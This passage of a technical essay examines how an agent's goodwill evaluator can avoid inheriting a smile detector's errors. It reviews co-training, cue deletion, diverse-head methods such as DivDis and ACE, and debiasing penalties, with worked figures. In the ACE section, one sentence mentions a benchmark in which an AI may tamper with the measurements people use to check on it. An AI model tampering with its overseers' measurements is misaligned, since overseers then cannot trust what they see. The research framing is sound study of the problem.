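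The rankings among clerks and among guests are still correct. A designer who thought to consider people's jobs could therefore estimate *A* and *B* separately for each group. But a con man who poses smiles may also return small favours, and that connection is harder to spot in a list of records.

Hiding the camera image from the concept evaluator may not hide the smile. The evaluator reads the agent's beliefs, which the agent formed using all its senses, including sight. If the designer deletes "he is smiling", the agent may still believe that he is in a good mood or that the meeting went well. To keep the smile out, the designer needs to give the evaluator an input that faces never influenced, such as a list of repaid loans. To check for leaks, the designer can take people independently known to be friends or enemies and, within each group, try to predict the smile detector's output from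 the evaluator's input. If the predictions are better than chance in either group, the input still contains information about the smile.

One existing system has nearly this layout. In *Emotion Recognition in Speech using Cross-Modal Transfer in the Wild*, Albanie, Nagrani and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise emotion in voices without any labelled speech. The labels came from a second network, which had learned to recognise facial expressions from about 35,000 pictures, each rated by ten people. This second network labelled the faces in YouTube interviews with 1,251 speakers, while the voice network received only the sound as input. The researchers report that the voice network could then classify emotion in two other collections of speech.

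The method assumes that a speaker's face and voice express the same emotion. That is reasonable for a system that reads displayed emotion, but it would be a problem for an evaluator of goodwill. Someone who puts on a smile for an interview probably puts on a warm voice too, so an evaluator that takes only voices as input could still inherit the face network's blind spot for performances. Standard tests might miss this. Albanie and colleagues point out that a speaker's true emotional state is usually unavailable, so researchers must measure agreement with human annotators, and a good performance may fool them as well.

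### Two views that teach each other

The hidden-view formula is closely related to a proof by Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. In *co-training*, two learners are trained on different parts of the same examples and label data for each other. Blum and Mitchell's example is a program that looks for the home pages of university courses. One learner uses the words on a page, and the other uses the words in links that point to it.

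Their theorem requires the two views to be conditionally independent and the rule to be of a kind that can be learned despite random label errors. Under these conditions, a predictor that is only slightly useful in one view can train an accurate learner in the other without any further labels. The proof treats the weak predictor's outputs as noisy labels. In the goodwill example, friendly people get the wrong label at a rate of 1 − *A* and unfriendly people at a rate of *B*. Learning is possible as long as these rates add up to less than 1, that is, as long as *A* is greater than *B*.

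If the designer knows the two rates, the proof also shows how to make the error rates in the two groups equal. With *A* at 0.9 and *B* at 0.2, the designer changes one in eleven of the "goodwill" labels, chosen at random, to "no goodwill". About 18% of the labels in each group are then wrong, and a threshold of one half is correct. If the rates are unknown, Blum and Mitchell suggest training a series of models with different numbers of changed labels and comparing them on a separate test set, which needs independent labels.

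In their experiment, the learners started with 12 correctly labelled pages from a collection of 1,051. In each of 30 rounds, each learner added the page it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. The table shows the average error rate, as a percentage, over five random splits of the data.

| Classifier | Trained on the 12 pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
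| Words on the page | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Words in links | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Both combined | 11.1 | 5.0 |

This is a large improvement from very few labels, but it comes from one task, and the initial labels were correct. Blum and Mitchell also have doubts about conditional independence. They call it somewhat plausible for web pages, because the person who writes a page is usually not the one who links to it. But they add that their theorem could be taken to show why the assumption isn't really plausible, presumably because it makes learning without labels so easy.

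Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced it with a much weaker condition. Suppose that at some point the face learner and the conduct learner are each confident about some of the friendly people. The share of friendly people about whom exactly one learner is confident must be at least *ε* times the smaller of two other shares: the share about whom both are confident and the share about whom neither is. Here *ε* is some fixed number above zero. There are then always enough people about whom one learner can teach the other.

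This allows the views to depend on each other quite strongly. In one of the researchers' examples, the data fall into clusters, and each cluster in one view goes with only three clusters in the other. Over many rounds, a label can spread to all the positive examples if the clusters are linked well enough.

The weaker condition works only if the learners are never "confident but wrong". A smile detector breaks this rule whenever somebody poses a smile. Balcan and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, making 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links join clusters of opposite classes. At all three rates, accuracy rose and then fell as the positive label spread through the negative clusters. It peaked roughly when the share of positives correctly covered and the share of negatives wrongly covered added up to 1, and a designer can't identify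 that point without independent labels.

The weaker condition also doesn't help the goodwill agent much. It relies on two learners improving each other over many rounds, but the smile detector is fixed and can't learn from the evaluator. So the designer gets only one round of labelling, and the guarantees for a single round require something much closer to conditional independence.

Making the smile detector trainable would allow more rounds, but training would then be aimed at removing disagreement. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, prove an error bound that justifies training two learners to agree. As Balcan and colleagues note, that analysis also assumes conditional independence. If the views share a source of error, the learners can agree by making the same mistakes, and the cross-check, which relies on disagreement, would miss them.

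### Deleting the words that produced the label

Hiding the cue is more practical with text classifiers, because a program can delete words. *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment* describes how researchers have often used positive and negative emoticons to label the mood of social media posts. AcaWiki's *Twitter as a corpus for sentiment analysis and opinion mining* summarises a project that trained a sentiment classifier on 300,000 tweets after removing the emoticons from the text, so the classifier had to learn from the other words.

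Dong and colleagues tested the same idea on the seed-word rule, whose mistakes a classifier learns to repeat with confidence. They deleted the seed words that had produced each training text's label and trained a classifier on the remaining text. They then kept the half of the labels in which this classifier was most confident and used them to train a final classifier.

They also tried *random deletion*, for designers who don't know what the seed words were. It deletes most of the words in every text at random. This sounds destructive, but a label usually comes from only one or two seed words, while many other words indicate the true topic. If a text has *s* seed words and *n* other useful words, and the program deletes each word with probability *p*, the chance that it removes every seed word and leaves at least one useful word is

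*p*^*s* × (1 − *p*^*n*).

The chance of success is highest when the deletion rate is *p* = (*s*/(*s* + *n*))^(1/*n*). A typical newsgroup post in their data had about 140 useful words, so with one seed word the best deletion rate is about 97%, which succeeds about 96% of the time. A typical film review had only 13 useful words, so the best rate falls to 82% and the chance of success to 76%.

The table compares the accuracy of the two methods, in per cent, with the accuracy the same training reached when the researchers kept only the correct labels.

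| Dataset | Seed deletion | Random deletion | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Newsgroups, 5 topics | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroups, 17 topics | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

On the newsgroup posts with five topics, training on all the rule's labels gave 80.1%, so seed deletion closed more than half of the gap between training on those labels and training on correct ones. On the 26 New York Times topics, the deletion methods scored about 40 percentage points higher than selecting labels by confidence without deletion.

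Removing the cue, in this case the seed words, was an important part of why random deletion helped. Random deletion also makes the classifier's task harder, which often improves learning from noisy data. To test whether this alone explained the benefit, the researchers deleted words at random but always kept the seed words. The classifier did significantly worse, although this kept only one or two extra words per text. When they deleted the seed words first, further random deletion helped only a little.

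Dong and colleagues also tried random deletion on labels from X-Class, a method that labels a text by how similar its overall meaning is to each topic. They saw no significant improvement and suspect this is because no particular words had produced the labels.

The goodwill agent could be in either position. The smile detector responds to one visible feature, as the seed-word rule does, but the agent may represent a smile in many places. Suppose 140 of its features are informative about a person's conduct. If one other feature reveals the smile, random deletion works as well as it does for the newsgroup posts. If 20 other features reveal it, even the best deletion rate removes all 20 and keeps at least one useful feature only about 65% of the time.

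### Separate predictors and a learning rate of zero

Byrnes's theory of social instincts includes two ideas about how a brain might control what its evaluators learn. They only partly apply to the goodwill agent, because he developed them to explain how people recognise one another's feelings, not to keep two detectors independent.

Byrnes suggests that a brain can have several predictors of the same signal, each using different data. His example is physiological arousal, the state of alertness that comes with a racing heart. One predictor uses sights and sounds, so it can react quickly to danger. Another uses the person's concepts of their own feelings. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe because it searches unlabelled concepts for the ones that go with actual arousal. It responds to threats more slowly, but it helps with planning because it can estimate how a plan would feel.

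A designer could also train one evaluator on everything the agent perceives and another on conduct alone. If both learn from the smile detector, the evaluator whose input includes faces will copy the detector, but the one trained only on conduct can disagree with the detector and the other evaluator. Different inputs help only if at least one evaluator's input excludes the smile, because evaluators that all receive "he is smiling" would learn much the same thing.

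The other idea is to limit when the predictor learns. Byrnes suggests that the brain sets the predictor's learning rate (how much each example changes it) to zero when the concept and the signal are not about the same thing. For example, someone reading about a furious character has the concept of rage in mind while their own body is calm. If the predictor learned from that moment, it would learn that rage goes with calm. In his account, it therefore learns only while people attend to their own feelings. It still produces outputs at other times, so it can respond when someone thinks about how another person feels.

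The goodwill agent has a similar problem if it is thinking about Alice, who cheated it last week, when Bob walks in smiling. The smile detector fires, and the evaluator would otherwise learn to associate thoughts of Alice with goodwill. Setting the learning rate to zero unless the agent is thinking about the person whose face is in view would prevent this error.

The timing rule wouldn't help with a con man. When he smiles at the agent and the agent is thinking about him, the cue and the concept are about the same person, but the label is still wrong. A designer could extend the rule to stop learning whenever someone has a reason to fake a smile, as a clerk at the front desk does. That would remove many of the wrong labels. However, smiles and goodwill occur together in most of the remaining encounters, so if the evaluator can see faces, it can't learn from those encounters which of the two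 to respond to. The timing rule is therefore more useful combined with hiding faces from the evaluator than as a substitute for it. Stopping all learning after a fixed period, as happens when a gosling imprints, would also preserve any mistakes the evaluator had already made.

In Byrnes's account of empathy, other people's smiles never serve as labels. People learn from experience that smiling goes with pleasure, partly by noticing when they smile themselves. The pleasure predictor learns only from their own pleasure. When they later see a friend smile, this activates the concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds. Byrnes also doubts that innate responses to facial expressions are the main explanation for empathy, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. On this account, a posed smile can still fool an observer, but it doesn't train the observer's predictor to accept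 posed smiles. A machine without anything like feelings of its own would need a different source of labels.

### The spider on the exercise bike

Even when the learning rate is above zero, the agent has many things in mind at once. In a discussion that Byrnes later posted, a critic said this was a problem for his theory, because if a spider appears in a dark corner, the predictor should learn to fear everything the person is thinking about, including the corner and whoever is standing nearby. Byrnes replied that attention shifts about ten times a second and that a spider seizes it, so the person is mostly thinking about the spider when the predictor learns.

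The critic then imagined a person exploring a dark basement alone when a spider lands on an old exercise bike. The person is paying attention to the bike but doesn't expect to become afraid of exercise bikes.

Byrnes more or less accepted that the predictor learns something about the bike. In his view, it learns that exercise bikes, this particular bike, this basement and this lighting are each weak evidence of danger. The same bike in the same basement would combine all of this evidence and might make the person nervous. A different bike in a bright gym would provide too little evidence for the person to notice any effect. If spiders jumped out of five exercise bikes in five different places over a few months, the person would start to feel the effect. If many other bikes turned out to be harmless, the association would presumably fade, or some other system would override it.

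This is a good reply for coincidences. The bike happened to be near the spider once, and later experience with bikes can correct the mistake because the spider detector doesn't fire when no spider is there. But the errors that matter most to a cross-check recur across situations. When an evaluator learns from smile labels, a polite enemy who smiles sets off the smile detector every time, so experience strengthens the mistaken association between politeness and goodwill.

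### What to spend independent labels on

All these methods eventually need some independent labels, which a designer can use for training, calibration or testing. These uses require very different numbers of labels.

A designer needs only a few correct labels to choose between a few known candidates. In the thousand encounters, the goodwill and smiling directions give different results only in the conflict cases, which are 12% of the total. A random sample of 24 encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one conflict case, and one correct label there is enough to reject the smiling direction. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If one candidate is right and a million others are each wrong at least 12% of the time, 132 correct labels are enough to reject all the wrong ones with 95% confidence. If the wrong candidates are each wrong only 1% of the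 time, the designer needs about 1,700.

The training set needs ordinary friends who smile and ordinary enemies who don't, as well as conflict cases. In every conflict case, the person either smiles and is hostile or doesn't smile and is friendly, so training on these cases alone would teach the evaluator that people who smile are hostile.

Mixing a few correct labels into a large set of smile labels achieves little. Of the 500 unfriendly people in the thousand encounters, 80 pose a smile, and the smile detector labels all 80 as friendly. If all labels count equally, an evaluator that sees faces needs more than 80 correct labels for such people before its output for them falls below one half. In a million encounters with the same proportions, it needs more than 80,000. The designer can avoid this by giving independent labels more weight or by reserving them for a separate step, such as choosing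 the direction the evaluator reads.

Calibrating an evaluator that can't see faces requires only *A* and *B*. With independent labels for 100 friendly and 100 unfriendly people, the designer can estimate the correct threshold of 0.55 to within about 0.05. But calibration can't fix a wrong ranking, so it makes sense to check for leaks first. With the same 200 labels, the designer could easily detect that unfriendly clerks set off the detector 80% of the time and unfriendly guests 10%, but probably couldn't detect a difference between 25% and 15%.

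The choice of which cases to label also matters. *Active learning* methods try to pick the most informative examples for a person to label, often the ones about which the model is least certain. This would be a mistake for the evaluator that sees faces, because it outputs 1 for posed smiles and 0 for deadpan friends, so a method that looks for uncertainty would send the designer to the 880 ordinary encounters first. Lu and Smith found a similar problem in an experiment with product descriptions, where correcting the least certain labels slightly lowered accuracy. The designer would do better to look for situations where there is a reason to expect the smile detector to be wrong, such as encounters with people whose jobs require them to smile.

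Research on weak supervision gives some evidence about small sets of correct labels, though less about how to divide them. Zhang and colleagues list seven methods that combine imperfect labelling rules and train a classifier in one step. Three of the seven also require correctly labelled data, and another requires the rules' error rates. Their survey also describes systems that propose rules and ask people whether each one is better than guessing, instead of asking them to label single examples. These systems performed better than standard active learning at a lower cost. But "a smile means goodwill" would pass that test, because smiles and goodwill go together in 88% of the encounters in the running example. People who judge rules therefore also need to say when a rule fails.

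### Why reusing a test spoils it

A test gives a fair estimate only if nothing about the evaluator depends on the test cases. Suppose a designer trains 20 evaluators and tests each on the same 60 conflict cases, and each evaluator's true rate of failing together with the smile detector is 5% on such cases. Each then has a 4.6% chance of passing, meaning it has no joint failure on any of the 60. If their results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. The designer might pick that evaluator and conclude with 95% confidence that its joint-failure rate is below 4.9%, when it is actually 5%.

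If the designer fixed the 20 candidates before looking at any results, they can correct the limit by dividing the accepted 5% risk of error by 20. This raises the limit after 60 clean cases from 4.9% to 9.5%, and getting back to 4.9% takes about 120 clean cases. The correction is stricter than necessary because evaluators trained on the same labels will usually pass or fail together.

The correction no longer works if the designer studies the failures and changes the next evaluator to avoid them. If one version misjudges a landlord who poses a smile, the designer may add landlords to the training data. The next version will then pass that case even if it has learned nothing about other people who pose smiles. Weak supervision has a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues explain that experts often write their labelling rules while looking at a small sample called a development set. The rules will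 tend to fit that sample better than new data, so the sample can't also serve as a fair final test.

A designer with 600 independent labels might therefore use 100 to check for leaks and choose between evaluators, use 200 for calibration, and keep 300 conflict cases for one final test. If the evaluator fails, those 300 cases can help train the next one, but the designer has to collect new cases to test it. Unused cases also go out of date, because people who want the agent's trust will change how they behave once they find out what it looks for.

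## Training for several readings of the labels or for less reliance on the cue

Hiding the face from the evaluator works only if the designer can find every trace of it in the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, the designer can change the training objective. One option is to train several evaluators that interpret the labels differently, then use a few independent labels to choose between them. Another is to train a single evaluator and penalise it for resembling a simple model that can learn little except the cue.

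### Two ways to read a happy face

HappyFaces, an image benchmark from the company Aligned AI, tests whether an algorithm can find more than one interpretation of its labels. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it, and all the remaining faces have the word SAD. A classifier can fit these labels perfectly using either the word or the expression. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of word and expression, such as a smiling face marked SAD. The algorithm has to use these images to produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word.

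Either classifier could be the right one, because the designer might have wanted to detect emotions or to read text. The algorithm should therefore find both and ask a person about an image on which the two classifiers disagree. Aligned AI calls the general problem *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept safely from a narrow training situation to a wider one.

The task is harder when the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images that break the pattern, is low. The test images contain the four combinations of word and face in equal numbers, so an algorithm that is right whenever word and face match, and guesses otherwise, scores 75%. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

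Aligned AI also tried the idea on an agent's reward. In the training levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin was somewhere else, an ordinary agent still ran right and mostly picked up the coin by accident. Aligned AI's agent explored the new levels without any reward, worked out both possible goals and asked a person to choose between two images. The company compared each agent with a baseline that only ran and jumped to the right. With that one answer, its agent beat the baseline by more than four times the ordinary agent's margin. A cautious version that pursued both goals without asking beat it by twice the ordinary agent's margin.

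### Training two heads to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe an algorithm for this kind of problem, called DivDis. It trains one network with two or more *heads*, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. With two heads, *f*₁ and *f*₂, training minimises

fit(*f*₁) + fit(*f*₂) + *λ*₁ × *I*(*f*₁, *f*₂) + *λ*₂ × (reg(*f*₁) + reg(*f*₂)).

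The fit terms are each head's log loss on the labelled data. *I* is the *mutual information* between the heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. For yes-or-no answers it is

*I* = Σ P(*a*, *b*) × log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P₁(*a*) × P₂(*b*))],

summed over the four combinations of answers *a* and *b*. It is zero if the answers are independent and about 0.69 if the heads always agree and say yes half the time. The optional reg terms keep each head's overall share of yes answers near an expected value, so that no head can escape the penalty by giving everything the same label.

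Independent answers are a better sign than opposite answers that the heads use different features. A head that always contradicts a background detector also relies on the background, so rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers could leave both relying on the same feature.

After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, obtains their correct labels and keeps the head that predicts the most of them correctly. In the example of cows on pasture and camels in the desert, labelling one image of a cow in the desert is enough to distinguish the animal detector from the background detector.

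Lee and colleagues tested the method on data from which they had removed every labelled example that broke the spurious correlation. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst combination of label and correlate. The earlier methods give more weight to difficult examples or groups, which doesn't help much when the exceptions are missing from the training data.

| Task | Spurious correlate | Ordinary training | Better of two earlier methods | DivDis |
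|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open mouths in celebrity photographs | lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive faces in celebrity photographs | smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | negation | 22.8 | 40.5 | 71.5 |

The gains are large, and DivDis used only 16 extra labels by default. On the bird and celebrity photographs, it did better with four labels than two methods that retrained a model using 128 labels. The training penalty mattered as much as the choice between heads. When the researchers trained two ordinary bird classifiers separately and picked the better one in the same way, the chosen classifier had a worst-group accuracy of only 36%.

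The attractive-faces task is the closest to judging goodwill, because attractiveness is also a judgement about a person and is correlated with smiling. It also has the smallest gain over earlier methods. The improvement was even smaller on a naturally occurring shortcut. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranks a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

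### When the readings rarely differ

DivDis works best if the two interpretations are independent on the unlabelled data. For balanced yes-or-no concepts, this means they disagree on about half the examples (a mix rate of 50%). D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models to disagree on as many unlabelled examples as possible, so it works best at a mix rate of 100%. The mix rate in the thousand encounters is only 12%, counting both smiles without goodwill and goodwill without smiles.

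*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) for lower mix rates. The designer must specify a minimum mix rate. If that is 10% and there are 1,000 unlabelled examples, ACE selects the 100 on which its heads are already most likely to disagree and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those. The number of selected examples rises gradually from zero during training.

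By default, ACE divides the selected examples equally between the two kinds of disagreement. For the goodwill agent, that would mean 50 smiling enemies and 50 deadpan friends, but there are only 40 deadpan friends, so training would push the heads to disagree about at least ten people on whom the correct interpretations agree. A variant avoids this by choosing the 100 most likely disagreements, regardless of kind.

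The researchers compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six image and text datasets. With a stated minimum mix rate of 10%, ACE was the most accurate when the true rate was 10%, but it became less accurate as the true rate rose. With a stated minimum of 50%, it was the best at true rates of 50% or more and did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues also report competitive results for ACE on a benchmark in which an AI may tamper with the measurements people use to check on it, even though ACE didn't need the measurements from cases where tampering was possible. This is encouraging because a tampered measurement resembles a faked smile.

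These results come from ACE's developers, some of whom work at Aligned AI, and the algorithm has a patent pending. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a test of it.

Independent researchers tested the older methods, DivDis and D-BAT, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Both could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix rate moved away from each method's ideal. Replacing the best network architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two heads or models didn't meaningfully improve results. The researchers assumed that the best candidate would always be chosen, so none of these losses came from choosing the wrong one. A few extra labels can't fix the problem if no candidate has learned the intended concept.

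These methods also need unlabelled examples in which the interpretations differ. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that does not need a separate unlabelled dataset, but if two evaluators agree on every available example, the designer cannot use those examples to choose between them.

### What wrong labels do to the heads

In HappyFaces, both interpretations fit every label, but in the thousand encounters, the smile labels match smiling better than goodwill. The fit terms therefore favour smiling for both heads, and only the disagreement penalty can move one of them towards goodwill.

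Suppose the designer applies DivDis to these encounters and uses the same people as the unlabelled set. A head that reads smiles has an average log loss of 0.13, and one that reads goodwill has a loss of 0.41. The mutual information between their answers is also 0.13. Lee and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 10 in most of their experiments, which makes the total

0.13 + 0.41 + 10 × 0.13 = 1.84.

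A head that outputs 0.55 for everybody has a loss of 0.69, but its output is unrelated to smiling. If it replaces the goodwill head, the total is only 0.13 + 0.69 = 0.82, so training favors a useless head over a correct one. A much smaller weight could reverse this, but if the weight is too small, both heads will rely on smiles.

A better plan is to remove the wrong labels before training. If the agent learns only from people with no reason to fake a smile, such as relatives and old friends, most conflict cases disappear from the labelled data. Smiling and goodwill then fit the labels almost equally well, which is the situation DivDis and ACE were designed for. The designer could use hotel staff and salesmen as the unlabelled set and get independent labels for a few of the people on whom the heads disagree. The smile detector can't supply these labels, because it would always favour the smiling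 head.

This plan should work better than using the smile labels as they are, but there seems to be no published test of it. It also requires goodwill to be among the interpretations the heads find. ACE tends to draw its boundaries through gaps in the data, on the assumption that human concepts are separated by such gaps. That may be true of cars and trucks, but many people are only mildly friendly, so there may be no clear gap between people with goodwill and people without it.

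### Pushing the evaluator away from a simple model

A designer can also train the main model to differ from a second model built to be too limited to learn much besides the cue. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision.

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) describe a method called ReBias in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. To stop an image classifier from relying on texture, for example, they train a second network that processes only small patches of the image, so it can recognise fur or water but has trouble with the shape of a whole animal. They penalise statistical dependence between the two networks.

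The penalty is the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true HSIC is zero only if the two networks' outputs are independent. A simple estimate from *m* images takes three steps:

1. For every pair of images, measure how similar the main network's two outputs are, and do the same for the limited network.
2. Subtract averages, so that a positive number means "more alike than usual" and a negative number means "less alike than usual".
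3. Multiply the two networks' numbers for each pair, add up the products and divide by (*m* − 1)².

If the limited network treats two images alike, the main network can reduce the penalty by treating them differently. With *f* as the main network and *g* as the limited one, the full objective is

min over *f* of { fit(*f*) + *λ* × max over *g* of [HSIC(*f*, *g*) − *λ*_g × fit(*g*)] }.

Both networks are trained to predict the labels, but the limited network is also trained to stay close to the main network, while the main network is trained to move away from the limited one.

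Bahng and colleagues tested ReBias on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. When the colour matched the digit in 99.7% of the training images, ReBias raised accuracy on digits with random background colours from 33.4% to 64.2%. At 99.9%, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 22.7%, but at 99% it fell slightly, from 89.1% to 88.1%. The gains were smaller on more realistic data. In an action-recognition task, the main network was trained on ordinary videos. Its accuracy on videos of mime artists performing without the usual props or scenery rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

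*RC2020 Report* (2021), an outside attempt to reproduce ReBias, averaged three runs of each experiment in the cases that converged, which suggests that training was not always stable.

### Why the penalty should depend on the truth

A limited model usually learns something true as well. The patch-based network in Bahng and colleagues' experiment classified nine kinds of object with 65.9% accuracy, even on a test that gave unusual textures more weight. Bahng and colleagues therefore penalise the main network's dependence on the limited one instead of requiring complete independence, so that the main network can keep some of what the limited one has learned.

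The goodwill agent has the same problem. A perfect evaluator approves 85% of the smiling people in the thousand encounters and 9% of the others, because most people who smile are friendly. Its output depends strongly on smiling, so a penalty on all dependence would penalize correct judgments.

With smile labels, the two terms of the training objective also conflict, because the fit term rewards the evaluator for predicting the smile detector's output and the penalty punishes it for doing so. The table shows the outputs that best fit the smile labels under three conditions, assuming unlimited data and an evaluator that can distinguish the four groups. "No overall dependence" means that smiling and unsmiling people receive the same average output. "No dependence given the truth" means that this holds among friends and, separately, among enemies.

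| Encounter | Number | No penalty | No overall dependence | No dependence given the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, ordinary | 460 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Friendly, deadpan | 40 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Unfriendly, posed smile | 80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Unfriendly, other | 420 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

If training removes the overall dependence of the evaluator's scores on smiling, the evaluator gives nearly everyone the same score, with a slightly higher average for enemies than for friends. A weaker penalty would give results between these and those of a copy of the smile detector. Removing only the dependence that remains once we know whether someone is a friend or an enemy produces the same outputs as the evaluator that never saw faces, even though 15% of the labels are wrong.

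Fairness researchers have used penalties of both kinds, as Bahng and colleagues note. But the conditional penalty requires knowing who is friendly, which is what the evaluator is supposed to learn. The designer can't use the smile labels instead, because the smile detector's output is the same for everyone with the same smile label. Within each of those groups, no evaluator's output can vary with the detector's, so the penalty would be zero for every evaluator, including an exact copy of the smile detector.

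A small set of independent labels could help, but the designer would have to choose the people carefully, because a random sample of 100 friends would include only about eight who weren't smiling, and 100 enemies only about 16 with posed smiles. Even if the set included more of these people, a large network might learn to meet the condition only for them.

The penalty on overall dependence would also work on a set with equal numbers from all four groups, because smiling is unrelated to goodwill there. In this example, if the designer measures dependence on such a set but still trains on the thousand smile labels, the best outputs are again 0.90 for friends and 0.20 for enemies. With other numbers, the outputs would match only approximately. DivDis also does best at a mix rate of 50% because the cue is unrelated to the concept at that rate. However, to assemble a balanced set, a designer needs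 to know who is friendly or have good reason to think that smiles are uninformative in some particular place.

### Giving more weight to what a biased model gets wrong

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, also train a biased model, but they use its mistakes to decide which examples the main model should concentrate on. The method relies on two observations. The first is that a spurious correlate does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. When 99% of coloured digits had the expected colour, a network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on a balanced test, while one trained to recognise the colour scored 99.97%. The second is that networks learn the easy correlate early and fit the exceptions later.

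The researchers therefore train two networks at once. The biased one uses generalized cross-entropy, the loss that Liu and colleagues used when retraining on confident cases. Here it makes the network concentrate on examples that it already finds easy, which strengthens its early preference for the correlate. The main network uses log loss, with each example weighted by

*W* = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss).

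Images that fit the correlate are easy for the biased network and get small weights, while exceptions get weights close to 1. When 99.5% of the training images fitted the correlate, this weighting raised accuracy on a balanced test from 35.3% to 63.4% for coloured digits, and from 17.9% to 31.7% for photographs of objects, where the correlate was a type of image corruption.

These datasets have correct labels, so an example that the biased network gets wrong is a useful exception. But with smile labels, a network that relies on smiles fails to match only the 30 labels that are random errors.

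Suppose the biased network has learned to read smiles in the thousand encounters and the main network still outputs 0.5 for everyone. The 30 randomly mislabelled encounters then get weights of 0.82 or 0.85, while no other encounter gets more than about 0.06. The mislabelled encounters are 3% of the data but receive 38% of the total weight. The method finds labels that go against the smile rather than people whose smiles are misleading. Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn randomly mislabelled examples late, just as they learn exceptions to a correlate late.

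A newer method probably has the same weakness. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds exceptions after training by slightly changing each input and checking whether the prediction flips. The idea is that the network handles most examples with a shared rule but has to fit each exception separately, which makes its predictions on exceptions more fragile. On the Waterbirds photographs, giving the detected examples more influence raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% that Kumar achieved with group labels. But an evaluator trained on smile labels classifies posed smiles by the same rule as real ones, so its fragile predictions would be on the smile detector's random errors, not on posed smiles.

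### What newer models change

Some of these benchmark results may have little bearing on current models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three newer vision models didn't seem to learn the background shortcut in Waterbirds at all, for reasons its authors couldn't explain. Better pretraining may have made the birds easier to recognise than the background. An agent would benefit in the same way if its representations made goodwill easier to recognise than smiles, but only while its labels were correct. If the labels tracked smiles instead, an evaluator that detected smiles would still fit them better than one that detected goodwill.

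Some evidence also suggests that moderate correlations do little harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes recovered concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and did worse beyond that. One specialised method still worked when the correlation was complete. In the thousand encounters, the correlation between smiling and goodwill is 0.76, so an ordinary probe might have trouble even with perfect labels.

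Identifying the spurious correlate doesn't always solve the problem either. In one collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches often appear next to harmless lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted such a patch into images of malignant lesions that a classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then misclassified 74.9% of them. After the researchers filtered the training data for patches and retrained the classifier, it still misclassified 59.9%.

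Most correction methods also need more information than a smile detector provides. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the compared methods required *group labels*, which give each example's correct class and whether the spurious feature is present. The smile detector can roughly indicate whether the feature is present, but the correct class has to come from independent labels.

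### Independence without accuracy

Even a method that separates the evaluator from the smile detector may not produce a good evaluator. In a toy problem that Benoit and colleagues analysed, D-BAT's second model learned the reverse of the shortcut when the unlabelled data were balanced. For the goodwill agent, that would be an evaluator that gives high scores to people who don't smile. An evaluator that scores people by their shoes could also disagree with the smile detector often without detecting goodwill.

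A coin toss is an extreme example, because its errors are independent of the smile detector's. If the agent trusted people only when the detector fired and the coin came up heads, it would trust about 50 of the 500 unfriendly people instead of 100. But it would also reject about 275 of the 500 friendly people, compared with 50 for the detector alone. An alarm that went off whenever the two disagreed would sound in about half of all encounters and catch only about half of the smile detector's errors. A designer who selects evaluators because they differ from the smile detector therefore also needs independent labels to measure how often each one is right, especially about people who pose a smile.
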